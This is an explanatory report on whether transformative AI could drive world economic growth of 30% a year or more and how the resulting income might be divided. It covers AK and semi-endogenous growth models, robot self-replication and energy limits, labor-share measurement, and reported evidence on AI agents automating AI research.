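# Explosive economic growth from advanced AI and how the gains would be divided

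## What explosive growth is and what a projection must answer

Explosive economic growth is growth in the world's output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the pace of the past century. The world economy has never grown that fast. Economists and AI researchers discuss the possibility because of transformative AI, a technology that does not yet exist. The term means AI, including robots, that can do essentially all economically valuable work. It would allow full automation, in which machines can do every task in production, including making more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed economists' models of this case in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that, under almost any standard assumptions, growth speeds up radically and workers' share of income shrinks. Whether most people would end up rich or poor depends chiefly on who owns the machines and how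 much of the income governments collect, neither of which a growth rate measures.

### Output and how fast it grows

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product is the same total for the world. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, explains that one can calculate the world figure by adding up the value of everything people buy, from food to haircuts, or by multiplying the number of people by their average income. The two results roughly agree because the money people spend on a product becomes somebody's income. A forecaster can therefore start from output and work out household incomes.

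Statisticians strip out price changes to get real GDP. Its growth is the average growth of all goods, with each good weighted by its current share of spending, and the weights matter a great deal. Suppose the output of computing services doubles in a year while everything else grows by 1%. If people spend 2% of their money on computing, real GDP grows by about 3%. If they spend 10%, it grows by about 11%. So one industry can explode while total growth stays ordinary. (The average also copes badly with goods that did not exist the year before.)

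Growth compounds, which makes rates hard to compare by eye. A quantity that grows at rate g a year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years:

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 17 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 2,620 times |

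Current world growth is near the top of this table. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and the advanced economies to grow 2.1%, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Davidson illustrates the bottom row with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

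Growth rates in theoretical papers may need converting before they are compared with annual rates, because many of these papers use continuous time. A continuous rate of 30% means growth of 35% over a full year, and annual growth of 30% corresponds to a continuous rate of about 26%.

### What produces output, and who earns from it

Growth models start from a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is

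Y = A · Kᵅ · L¹⁻ᵅ

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers, software) and L is human labor. A is total factor productivity: whatever lets the same inputs yield more, technology above all. It differs from labor productivity, which is output per hour of work and which also rises when workers simply get more machines.

If α is one third, doubling capital alone raises output by 26%. Doubling it again adds another 26% but takes twice as many new machines. Doubling capital and labor together doubles output. Davidson illustrates the diminishing returns to capital with laptops. The first billion go to the people whose work gains most from them, but after ten billion, another billion make little difference because nobody is free to use them. Under these conditions, saving and investing alone cannot sustain growth. The developed world has also needed technology that makes each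 worker more productive, and Trammell and Korinek put its pace at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

The exponent α also determines how income is divided. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output, so under this formula the owners of capital receive a fraction α of all income, called the capital share. The rest goes to workers and is called the labor share. The usual round numbers are one third for capital and two thirds for labor. These shares matter for growth as well as for fairness. If capital grows by 30% in a year while labor and technology stay constant, output rises by about 9% when α is one third and by the full 30% when α is one.

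Labor's and capital's shares of income are hard to measure. The US accounts for 2019, as set out in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023), can give three quite different figures for labor's share. Employees' pay was $11.4 trillion and GDP was $21.5 trillion, a ratio of 53%. But GDP includes taxes on production, which go to neither labor nor capital, and the income of the self-employed, which mixes the two. (An Uber driver earns partly from driving and partly from owning a car.) Excluding both raises labor's share to 62%, which is close to the measure Karabarbounis prefers. Also subtracting depreciation, the part of output that only replaces worn-out capital, raises it to about three quarters.

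The choice of measure also affects the trend. In the official US series, which covers businesses outside farming, labor's share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001, the Federal Reserve's Barr said in a speech covered by EconoTimes in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). But Bridgman's *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?* (2017) found that labor's share net of depreciation and production taxes was still within its historical range. DiSalvo and York's Tax Foundation article, *Capital Is Not Taking Half of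 America's Income*, put capital's share of gross income at only 17% to 24%.

Most of this disagreement is about what belongs in the denominator. The gross figure is the natural one for a production function, since replacing worn-out machines uses up real output. There is a case for using the net figure to ask who is getting richer, and the gap between the two could widen if more of the capital stock is computers and software, which wear out or go out of date quickly. It would be a mistake to start a projection at two thirds and then check it against a series that now stands at 52.8%, because much of the apparent fall would come from the change of definition.

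### Explosive, superexponential and one-time growth

The 30% threshold comes from Davidson's full study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. It applies to gross world product, so a boom in one country counts only if it raises world growth to that rate. The threshold is ten times the recent 3%, not a natural breakpoint. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened the definition by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes fast growth that only recovers lost output. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it then recovered to 95, growth in the recovery year would be 36%, but the world would still be poorer than before the disaster.

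Some authors define the technology by the growth it causes. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year, which makes it true by definition that transformative AI brings very fast growth. A projection needs to leave the effect on growth as an open question, so it needs a definition based on what the machines can do.

Superexponential growth, which is often discussed alongside explosive growth, means that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. An economy that grows by exactly 30% every year is explosive but only exponential. In Trammell and Korinek's example of superexponential growth, robots double their numbers in the first year, triple them in the second, and so on. Such growth need not reach infinity by some date, though many people assume it must. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows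 that this depends on the form of the equation. With the most common equation, dA/dt = k·Aʳ with r above 1, A does reach infinity at a finite date. With dA/dt = A·log A, growth eventually outruns every exponential, but A stays finite at every date. Even where a model does reach infinity, Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the real quantity would. The sensible reading is that something outside the model would limit growth first.

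A one-time rise in output is different from sustained faster growth. An economy growing at 2% a year is 1.5 times its starting size after 20 years. If a technology also raises output by 30% once, the economy is 1.9 times its starting size, whereas growth of 30% every year would make it 190 times as large. Automation can easily produce a one-time rise. In a model by Aghion and colleagues that Davidson discusses, automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only for a while, and faster growth lasts only if more tasks keep being automated. If the whole 30% rise came within a single year, that year would pass the 30% test, and Erdil and Besiroglu do count such a surge as one route to explosive growth. A projection therefore needs to give the path of output over time, because a single growth rate may not show whether the rise is one-time or sustained. Published scenarios use both kinds of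 number. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes Goldman Sachs's 7% rise in annual world GDP over ten years and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30% growth every year.

### The historical record

For about 150 years, income per person in the richest countries has grown by around 2% a year. This steady growth is one of the regularities, along with a roughly constant labor share, that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957, and economists designed much of modern growth theory to reproduce it. Poorer countries can grow faster for a time. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, multiplying more than thirtyfold, largely by catching up with technology that richer countries already had. This is good evidence that a very large society can build, move and retrain at such a pace, but weaker evidence about how fast the most advanced economies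 can grow, because they have no one to copy.

Over a longer span, growth has accelerated. In the data used in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), world output growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. If this pattern continued, 30% growth would seem close. Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of explosive growth.

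A popular explanation for the past acceleration of economic growth is population growth. More people have more ideas, some of those ideas, such as better farming methods, help feed more people, and the larger population has ideas even faster. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that growth over the very long run had been roughly proportional to the number of people alive. He also compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another, and their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. This feedback ended around 1880 with the demographic transition, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children even as incomes rose, so new ideas raised incomes instead of population. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, which is consistent with this explanation.

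The ancient figures behind this argument are very uncertain, and Davidson concedes that growth may have been roughly flat from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. Most papers on the subject instead favor a one-time increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which gives less reason to expect another. Roodman's own model fits badly in two periods, underestimating growth around the Industrial Revolution and overestimating it after 1960. Ben Garfinkel raised doubts of this kind in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* In his reply, Roodman writes the growth rate as g = s·yᴮ, where y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. He reads Garfinkel as testing and rejecting B = 1, which would make the growth rate proportional to the economy's size. But growth is superexponential for any B above zero, and Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5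 times as fast.

The historical record does not show whether growth will accelerate again. But 30% annual growth is not impossible just because nobody has seen it, since the same reasoning would have ruled out 3% in 1400. The record also suggests that the question to ask is whether AI systems that an economy can build from its own output would restart the feedback loop that falling birth rates stopped.

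### Public and private hands

"Who gets the money?" is several questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. The national accounts record who first receives income. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) splits the value that production creates into the pay of employees, the operating surplus of companies and the mixed income of the self-employed. Labor and capital shares are calculated from this initial split, and they do not show who owns the companies or who finally consumes the goods.

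In an example from Karabarbounis, an economy produces $100 of output. Companies pay $60 to workers, so the labor share is 60%. They keep the other $40 as profit, of which they pay out $20 in dividends and spend $20 on new machines. Households consume the remaining $80 of output. We can add a government to this example, with invented numbers. It collects $12 in tax on wages, and a public wealth fund (a publicly owned fund that holds shares and uses the returns for the public) owns a quarter of the companies and so receives $5 of the dividends. The public share, the fraction of GDP that governments or publicly owned funds receive before they spend it or pay it out, is 17%. The labor share is still 60%, because taxes and ownership do not change who earned the income first.

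If the government then sends the whole $17 to households as cash, private consumption is still $80, though different people may be doing the consuming. If it spends the money on running hospitals, part of the consumption is public. The $20 of new machines belongs to the shareholders, with a quarter of it belonging to the fund, but nobody has consumed any of it yet.

Karabarbounis warns against treating laborers and capitalists as separate groups of households, since people who live mainly on wages can also receive dividends and interest. With a capital share of 90%, incomes could be very equal if everyone owned similar amounts of capital, or extremely unequal if a few families owned nearly all of it.

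### The questions in order

A projection has to start with how fast output grows, because everything else is a fraction of that total. The next question is which goods make up the growth, because ten times the output does not mean ten times the housing if most of the increase is in computing. The remaining questions are, in order, how income is divided between workers and capital, who owns the capital, and what share of GDP goes to the public through taxes or public ownership.

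The order matters because the answers multiply. Suppose a public fund owns 5% of a country's capital and the capital share of income is one third. The fund's claim on income is then 1.7% of GDP. If output grows tenfold and the capital share rises to 90%, the same stake brings in 45% of the original GDP, 27 times as much as before. Growth contributes a factor of 10 and the shift toward capital a factor of 2.7, so an error in either factor changes the public's projected income by the same proportion.

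## Calculating growth when machines can do all the work

### Why adding machines is not enough today

An economy has to replace its worn-out machines before it can add any. As long as production needs people, replacement eventually uses up all the investment. This example uses the production function Y = A · Kᵅ · L¹⁻ᵅ, where Y is output, K is capital, α is one third, and technology A and labor L are held at 1. People invest 30% of output each year, and 10% of the capital wears out. With one unit of capital, output is 1, investment is 0.3 and wear is 0.1, so the capital stock grows by 20%. But output rises much more slowly than capital. At 5.2 units of capital, output is only 1.73, and investment and wear are both 0.52, so growth stops. With a higher saving rate, growth would still stop, but at a higher level of capital and output.

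Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people today consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing old equipment, because there would be no one to staff extra factories. Rich economies keep growing through technology that makes workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek point out that this kind of technology also tends to be the most profitable to develop, since labor is the scarce input.

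### The AK formula

Under full automation, a new machine no longer needs a worker. Labor drops out of the production function, α becomes 1, and output is

Y = A · K

Economists call this an AK economy. K is now the number of robots, including the factories, power plants and computers they use. A no longer means technology in general. It is the number of robots that one robot could build in a year if it did nothing else. The growth rate follows in four steps:

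1. K robots produce A·K in a year.
2. A fraction s of this output becomes new robots, which adds s·A·K. People consume the rest.
3. A fraction d of the existing robots wears out, which removes d·K.
4. The number of robots therefore changes by (sA − d)·K. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − d

K has canceled out, so growth does not slow down as robots accumulate. The millionth robot adds as much output as the first.

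Suppose there are 100 robots, with s = 0.3, A = 1 and d = 0.1. In a year they produce the equivalent of 100 robots, of which 30 become new robots, while 10 old ones wear out. The year ends with 120 robots, a growth rate of 20%. If A doubles to 2, they produce the equivalent of 200 and add 60, and the year ends with 150. Growth more than doubles, from 20% to 50%, because the number of robots that wear out is still 10.

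| s | A | d | Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.1 | 50% | 1.7 years | 58 times |

Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth. With these values of s and d, growth passes 30% a year only if A is above about 1.33, and if A is below 0.33, the robots wear out faster than they replace themselves.

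The saving rate may not stay at 0.3 either. In the standard model of saving, consumption grows at (r − δ)/η, where r is the return on capital, δ is people's impatience and η measures how quickly they value extra consumption less as they consume more. In the example, r is A − d, or 90%. With δ at 2% and η at 1.5, growth would be 59% a year, and people would have to reinvest about 69% of output. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, cites estimates of η from about 1 to 2. Competition could push saving up further. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years.

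### Better robots and superexponential growth

If A rises by 10% a year from 1 instead of staying constant, with s and d as before, the number of robots grows by 20% in the first year and by 61% in the tenth. After ten years there are 24 times as many robots, each 2.6 times as productive, so output is 61 times its starting level, compared with 6.2 times with constant A. This growth is superexponential, but output stays finite at every date.

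Trammell and Korinek argue that A is likely to rise because, once labor is no longer the scarce input, inventors gain most from making machines better at building machines. Lower saving would be unlikely to prevent the acceleration, because in their model it could do so only if people became ever less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer.

Their review concludes that automating production alone would raise growth sharply, even if technology kept improving at an ordinary pace, but that automating research alone might not, because production would still need people and new ideas may keep getting harder to find. Automating research could still matter a great deal by bringing forward the machines that automate production. Full automation also does not have to wait for a sudden breakthrough. If machines that do all human work can be built at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually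 make them worth building.

### Hanson's early model

In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, calculated growth before and after computers become able to do any human job. In his simplest model, growth is

g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), n is population growth (1.5%) and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35%, which halves them every two years). The exponents on labor, ordinary capital and computers are α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. These numbers give growth of 4.3% a year. When machines can replace workers, computers take over labor's exponent, so α falls to 0 and γ rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45%, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. (The 45% is a continuous rate, equivalent to 57% over a full year.)

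Nearly all of the jump comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, the same formula would give only 4.3% growth even with machines doing every job. Hanson wanted a conservative estimate, so he assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, whereas an AK economy can grow quickly with no technical progress. His model is generous in other ways, since nothing in it wears out and new machines are ready for use immediately.

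### How fast could robots copy themselves?

Some animals reproduce far faster than any factory. An octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which means doubling about every 20 days. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, uses this growth rate as a lower bound on how high A could eventually go. He argues that evolution probably did not find the fastest possible design, and that robots could divide the work along a long supply chain, whereas each octopus egg has to grow into a whole octopus by itself.

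The comparison shows that matter can be organized into copies of a complex machine very quickly. It is weaker evidence about an economy, because an octopus eats food made by other organisms, while robots would have to produce all their own inputs. Trammell accepts that octopuses reproduce this fast only when resources are plentiful. He cites Davidson and Hadshar, who argued in 2025 that superintelligent robots set on copying themselves ever faster would probably reach something like this speed before natural resources ran short. His own median forecast for the peak growth rate of real GDP is far lower, about ten times today's rate, because he gives weight to bottlenecks and to the odd behavior of GDP when new goods appear.

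Binder starts from existing industry instead. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables of the equipment each industry holds. Suppose a dollar of yearly output uses up m dollars of materials and requires k dollars of machinery, of which a fraction d wears out each year. If the owners reinvest everything, growth is

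g = (1 − m)/k − d

This is the AK formula with s = 1 and A = (1 − m)/k. With 50 cents of materials, 80 cents of machinery and 10% wear, it gives 52.5%. Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries at once and finds the fastest rate at which they could all expand together, called the von Neumann growth rate. He assumes full automation but otherwise keeps the production methods of 2017. The results are continuous rates:

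| Cumulative assumptions | Plants run as they do now | Plants run at wartime intensity | Doubling time at wartime intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining needs twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

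The cost of robots lowers growth only slightly because it should be small compared with the value of what they produce. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. That price is a guess about mass production. In Binder's longer series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the wartime-intensity rate from 0.79 to 0.46, although he writes in his short article that such an increase would make no significant difference.

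In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also allows production methods to change. The robot economy can drop offices and other things that only human workers need, use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labor and less machinery. A steel mill in 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less capital per ton, which would save money if robot labor were cheap. With these changes, his central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

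*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, an older engineering survey, estimates that a modern industrial park or machine shop might replicate itself in months to a year. Binder notes that Hanson's figure and Davidson and Hadshar's estimates are also close to his own. The match with Hanson is partly luck, since it depends on how fast computer prices happened to be falling. The input-output estimate is the most useful for a projection because it uses existing machinery. However, it measures physical output, and converting that into real GDP is a separate problem.

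This rate also assumes an economy that has already reorganized itself to build machines. Today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double after full automation becomes possible. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output has been doubling every six months. At that pace, production would reach 500,000 a year in two and a half years. Current supplies of high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, would limit production to roughly that level, though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

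### Energy, materials and construction time

Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth, which Trammell and Korinek take as a sign that energy will not stop growth soon. But if energy use grew in step with an economy that doubled every year, it would match all incoming sunlight in about 12 years. Fuels and nuclear plants also add heat to the planet, and after six doublings the energy people used would equal about 1% of incoming sunlight. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that such constraints rule out explosive growth altogether, since better efficiency leads people to use more energy in total. The numbers support the narrower conclusion that physics limits how large the economy can become on Earth, but leaves room for it to grow a thousandfold first if most of the energy is solar.

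Energy also limits growth, because a power system has to produce as much energy as it takes to build another one. If that takes T years, growth cannot exceed 1/T. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates an energy payback time of 1.6 years for today's utility-scale solar power, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. For the whole economy, electrified with current solar technology, the maximum falls to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of about 17 months.

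Today's solar panels are heavy because they have to last for decades. An economy that doubles every few months could use thin plastic sheets that last one year. Binder estimates that such a system, with batteries and 1,000 kilometers of power lines, could generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. The system could double in about 16 days once the factories and delays in building them are included. These figures describe the fastest one industry could grow and are not a forecast for the economy. They depend on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder thinks robots and computer chips may be harder to expand than energy.

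Oil is the material most likely to run short. Building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most reserves, which is one reason Binder considers electrification. Metals matter less, because aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses and mining is only about 1% of output. Mining does get harder as better ores run out, though. The copper ore that miners use has fallen from about 2% purity in 1900 to about 0.5% now, and supplying an economy ten times today's size would take roughly 3.3 times as much mining capital per ton.

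Trammell and Korinek treat land and other natural resources as a fixed input that earns 5% of income. The steady growth rate is then g = a/(1 − α), where a is the growth rate of technology and α is the exponent on everything except resources. Before automation, with α at one third, technology growth of 1% gives output growth of 1.5%. After automation, α is 0.95 and the same technology growth gives output growth of 20%. So even a small role for scarce resources makes growth exponential rather than superexponential, though still very fast.

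Construction time becomes more important as growth speeds up. If new capital takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate satisfies

g = c · e^(−gτ)

where c is the rate without any delay. With c = 0.8 and a delay of one year, growth is 0.49. Making the machines ten times as productive raises c to 8 but growth only to 1.6, about three times as much. Very high values of A are therefore worth little unless construction also gets faster. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years.

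### When the formula does not apply

A common mistake is to use g = sA − d while a necessary task still needs people. Suppose robots can build robots without help but consumer goods still need human labor, with α at one third. The number of robots can then grow by 20% a year while consumption grows by only about 6%. If machines are an even poorer substitute for the workers who make consumer goods, consumption can grow only as fast as those workers become more productive.

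The size of the error depends on how well machines can make up for the missing people. When Hanson reserves jobs with a 5% share of output for humans, the doubling time rises from 18 to 27 months. In his formula, cheap computers partly compensate for scarce workers. Without this compensation, the work left to people eventually limits growth. Binder considers a case in which people must still do one task in 20. If everyone moved into that task, output could rise 20-fold before it needed more workers. At 20% a year this would take about 16 years, after which growth would depend on how quickly people got better at the remaining task. Continuing to use the AK formula would give a 237-fold rise after 30 years.

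Binder expects the remaining tasks to be automated before the economy grows 20-fold, but this is a forecast about technology that does not follow from the input-output tables. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that weak links like these unautomated tasks would greatly slow the acceleration in growth.

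## Adding research done by AI

A projection in which robots improve by 10% a year needs an explanation for that rate. Improvements come from research, which gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Today the researchers are people, and their number grows slowly. If AI did the research, an economy could add researchers as fast as it could build computers, and the resulting technology would help pay for more computers. This loop could keep growth accelerating or only make some discoveries happen sooner, depending largely on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

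### Steady growth with human researchers

Economists usually study this with a semi-endogenous growth model. In such a model growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the modeler takes as given. The core of the model is the idea production function. In the version that Erdil and Besiroglu use, technology grows at the rate

g_A = θ · R^λ / A^φ

A is the level of technology and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and θ is a constant that sets the units.

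The ratio λ/φ matters most in the long run. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it was about 0.32 for the US economy. At that value, each time technology doubles, it takes 8.7 times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate.

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate n. Technology growth then settles at

g_A = (λ/φ) · n

If technology grew faster than this rate, growth would slow because ideas would get harder to find more quickly than new researchers arrived, while below this rate the extra researchers would more than make up for the harder ideas and growth would pick up. With n at 1% a year, technology grows by 0.32% a year.

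Rich countries have done better than that, with income per person growing by about 2% a year. If capital's exponent α is one third, this requires technology growth of only about 1.3% a year, because better technology also leads people to build more capital. At a ratio of 0.32, research effort then has to grow by about 4.2% a year, much faster than the population. A country can sustain this for a long time, but not indefinitely, by moving more of its people into research.

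A one-time increase in the number of researchers raises the growth rate only temporarily. If their number doubled and then resumed growing at rate n, technology would grow faster for some years and end up about 25% above its old path. An AI tool that doubled every researcher's output would have the same effect.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the semi-endogenous account fits history fairly well. It implies that over long periods, output cannot grow much faster than the population can. This limits sustained growth to around 3% a year, close to the fastest on record. They accept that other explanations, such as better institutions, deserve some weight.

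### When output can buy researchers

People do not have more children because a laboratory needs staff, but a company with more revenue can buy more computers. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A · K^β, where K includes the AI systems that do the work, and let spending on research rise with output. To see what happens, follow a 1% rise in output through one round:

1. It pays for 1% more research, which eventually raises technology by λ/φ, or 0.32%.
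2. It pays for 1% more capital, which raises output by β percent.
3. Together these raise output by 0.32 + β percent.

If the total is more than 1%, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates. The condition for superexponential growth is therefore

λ/φ + β > 1

With the ratio at 0.32, β has to be above 0.68. Here are three cases:

| Case | β | λ/φ + β | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
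| AI does research, but production still needs people | 0.33 | 0.65 | Steady |
| AI does everything, but natural resources earn 5% of income | 0.95 | 1.27 | Accelerating |
| AI does everything | 1 | 1.32 | Accelerating |

In the first case, with the population growing by 1% a year, automating research raises long-run output growth from about 1.5% to only about 1.9%. This agrees with Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research alone might not raise growth sharply. The second case changes their result for an economy with scarce land, where growth was fast but steady and technology was assumed to improve at a constant rate. If AI research speeds up technological progress as the economy expands, growth accelerates despite the scarce land.

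The acceleration can start slowly. Take the robot economy that grows by 20% a year (s = 0.3, A = 1, d = 0.1) and add AI research that at first improves the robots by 1% a year. Research spending rises in step with output, λ is 1 and λ/φ is 0.32:

| Year | Output without research | Output with AI research | Growth that year with AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 21% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 31% |
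| 15 | 15 | 50 | 48% |
| 20 | 38 | 808 | 102% |

Research by AI makes a modest difference in the first decade, but by year 20 the robots are 3.2 times as productive as at the start. With a fixed number of human researchers and the same initial productivity growth of 1% a year, they would be only 17% more productive by then.

The ratio of 0.32 comes from a period when people did the research, and nobody knows whether it will hold for machines. But if β is 1, any ratio above zero is enough for acceleration, and a lower one only delays it. The argument depends much more on β than on the ratio, and so on whether machines can replace people throughout production.

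Erdil and Besiroglu also make an argument that doesn't depend on research. It works much like an AK economy, with cheap AI workers in place of robots. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000, based on a guess that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If software could use that hardware as efficiently as the brain does, output would grow by more than 30% a year at any saving rate above about 20%. At a saving rate of 30%, the hardware could cost up to about $27,000 per worker and still allow 30% growth. The weak point is the guess about the brain, since a tenfold error in it would change the cost tenfold.

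### Feedback between research sectors

An economy has many kinds of technology, which improve at different rates. AI companies are automating software research first, while work on chips, robots or medicine still depends heavily on people and laboratories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the semi-endogenous model to a network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive.

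This creates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software makes AI researchers more capable, and they improve both software and chips. Better chips can then run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, which in their paper means superexponential, if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

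A simplified version with two research sectors shows how the loops add up. Suppose the amount of AI research labor depends on the quality of software, the quality of chips and the money spent on computing, which rises with output. Each sector has its own ratio λ/φ, written ρ, and AI does a fraction f of its research. A 1% increase in AI research labor then improves software by ρₛfₛ percent and chips by ρ_c·f_c percent, and raises output by e percent. All three increase AI research labor again, so growth accelerates if

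ρₛfₛ + ρ_c·f_c + e > 1

The first two terms represent the technological loop, and e represents the economic loop. If there is only one research sector and AI does all the research, this has the same form as Erdil and Besiroglu's condition.

Suppose, using invented values, that AI does all software research and ρₛ is 0.9. A 1% improvement leads to a further 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The total approaches 10%, so the loop amplifies the first improvement almost tenfold before dying out. Now suppose AI also does 5% of chip research, with ρ_c at 2, and 5% of the labor in production, which makes e about 0.05. The sum is 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.05, which is above the threshold of 1, so growth accelerates. When software research is already close to the threshold, a little automation elsewhere can be enough to make growth accelerate.

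Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite.

Two things determine a date like this. One is how far the loops exceed the threshold, and the other is how fast technology is improving at the start. In the equation dA/dt = k · Aʳ, with r above 1, the singularity arrives after

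T = 1 / ((r − 1) · g)

years, where g is the starting growth rate. With r at 1.2 and technology that already improves at a continuous rate of 100% a year, T is 5 years. With the same r and a starting rate of 2%, it is 250 years. Halving r − 1 doubles the wait in both cases. AI software has been improving far faster than the technology of the economy as a whole, so a model calibrated to AI progress can reach a singularity within a few years, while one calibrated to national productivity statistics may need centuries.

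This also helps to reconcile the six-year result with the first case in the table of β values, where research automation barely changed long-run growth. The first case applied the economy-wide ratio of 0.32 to all research. In a network, software research can have a much higher ratio, and its improvements also make the AI systems doing that research better. Which calculation is more accurate depends on how quickly software ideas get harder to find when computing power is fixed, and on how much software progress helps other sectors. A projection should try a range of values for both before giving a date.

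Research tasks that AI cannot yet do are bottlenecks. As with production, if people must still do a tenth of the work, research can run at most ten times as fast as it originally did, and this limit doubles each time that share halves. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. But if the last tenth of the work proved very hard to automate, the acceleration would stop at that point.

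### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The six-year result starts from an economy in which AI already does all software research. No company has reached that point, but three leading ones have published evidence of their progress or let outsiders collect it.

OpenAI has the most detailed figures on tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents complete 46% of research tasks without help when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to a Russian account of the findings, *ИИ-агенты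 OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

The same article reports that the agents' running time rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The models' rate of improvement changed much less. OpenAI's tracked frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. That is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's own estimate of the trend since late 2024, which is 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index differ.

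People still supply most of the main ideas. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind the recent models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas together with the coding agent Codex. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI nevertheless aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

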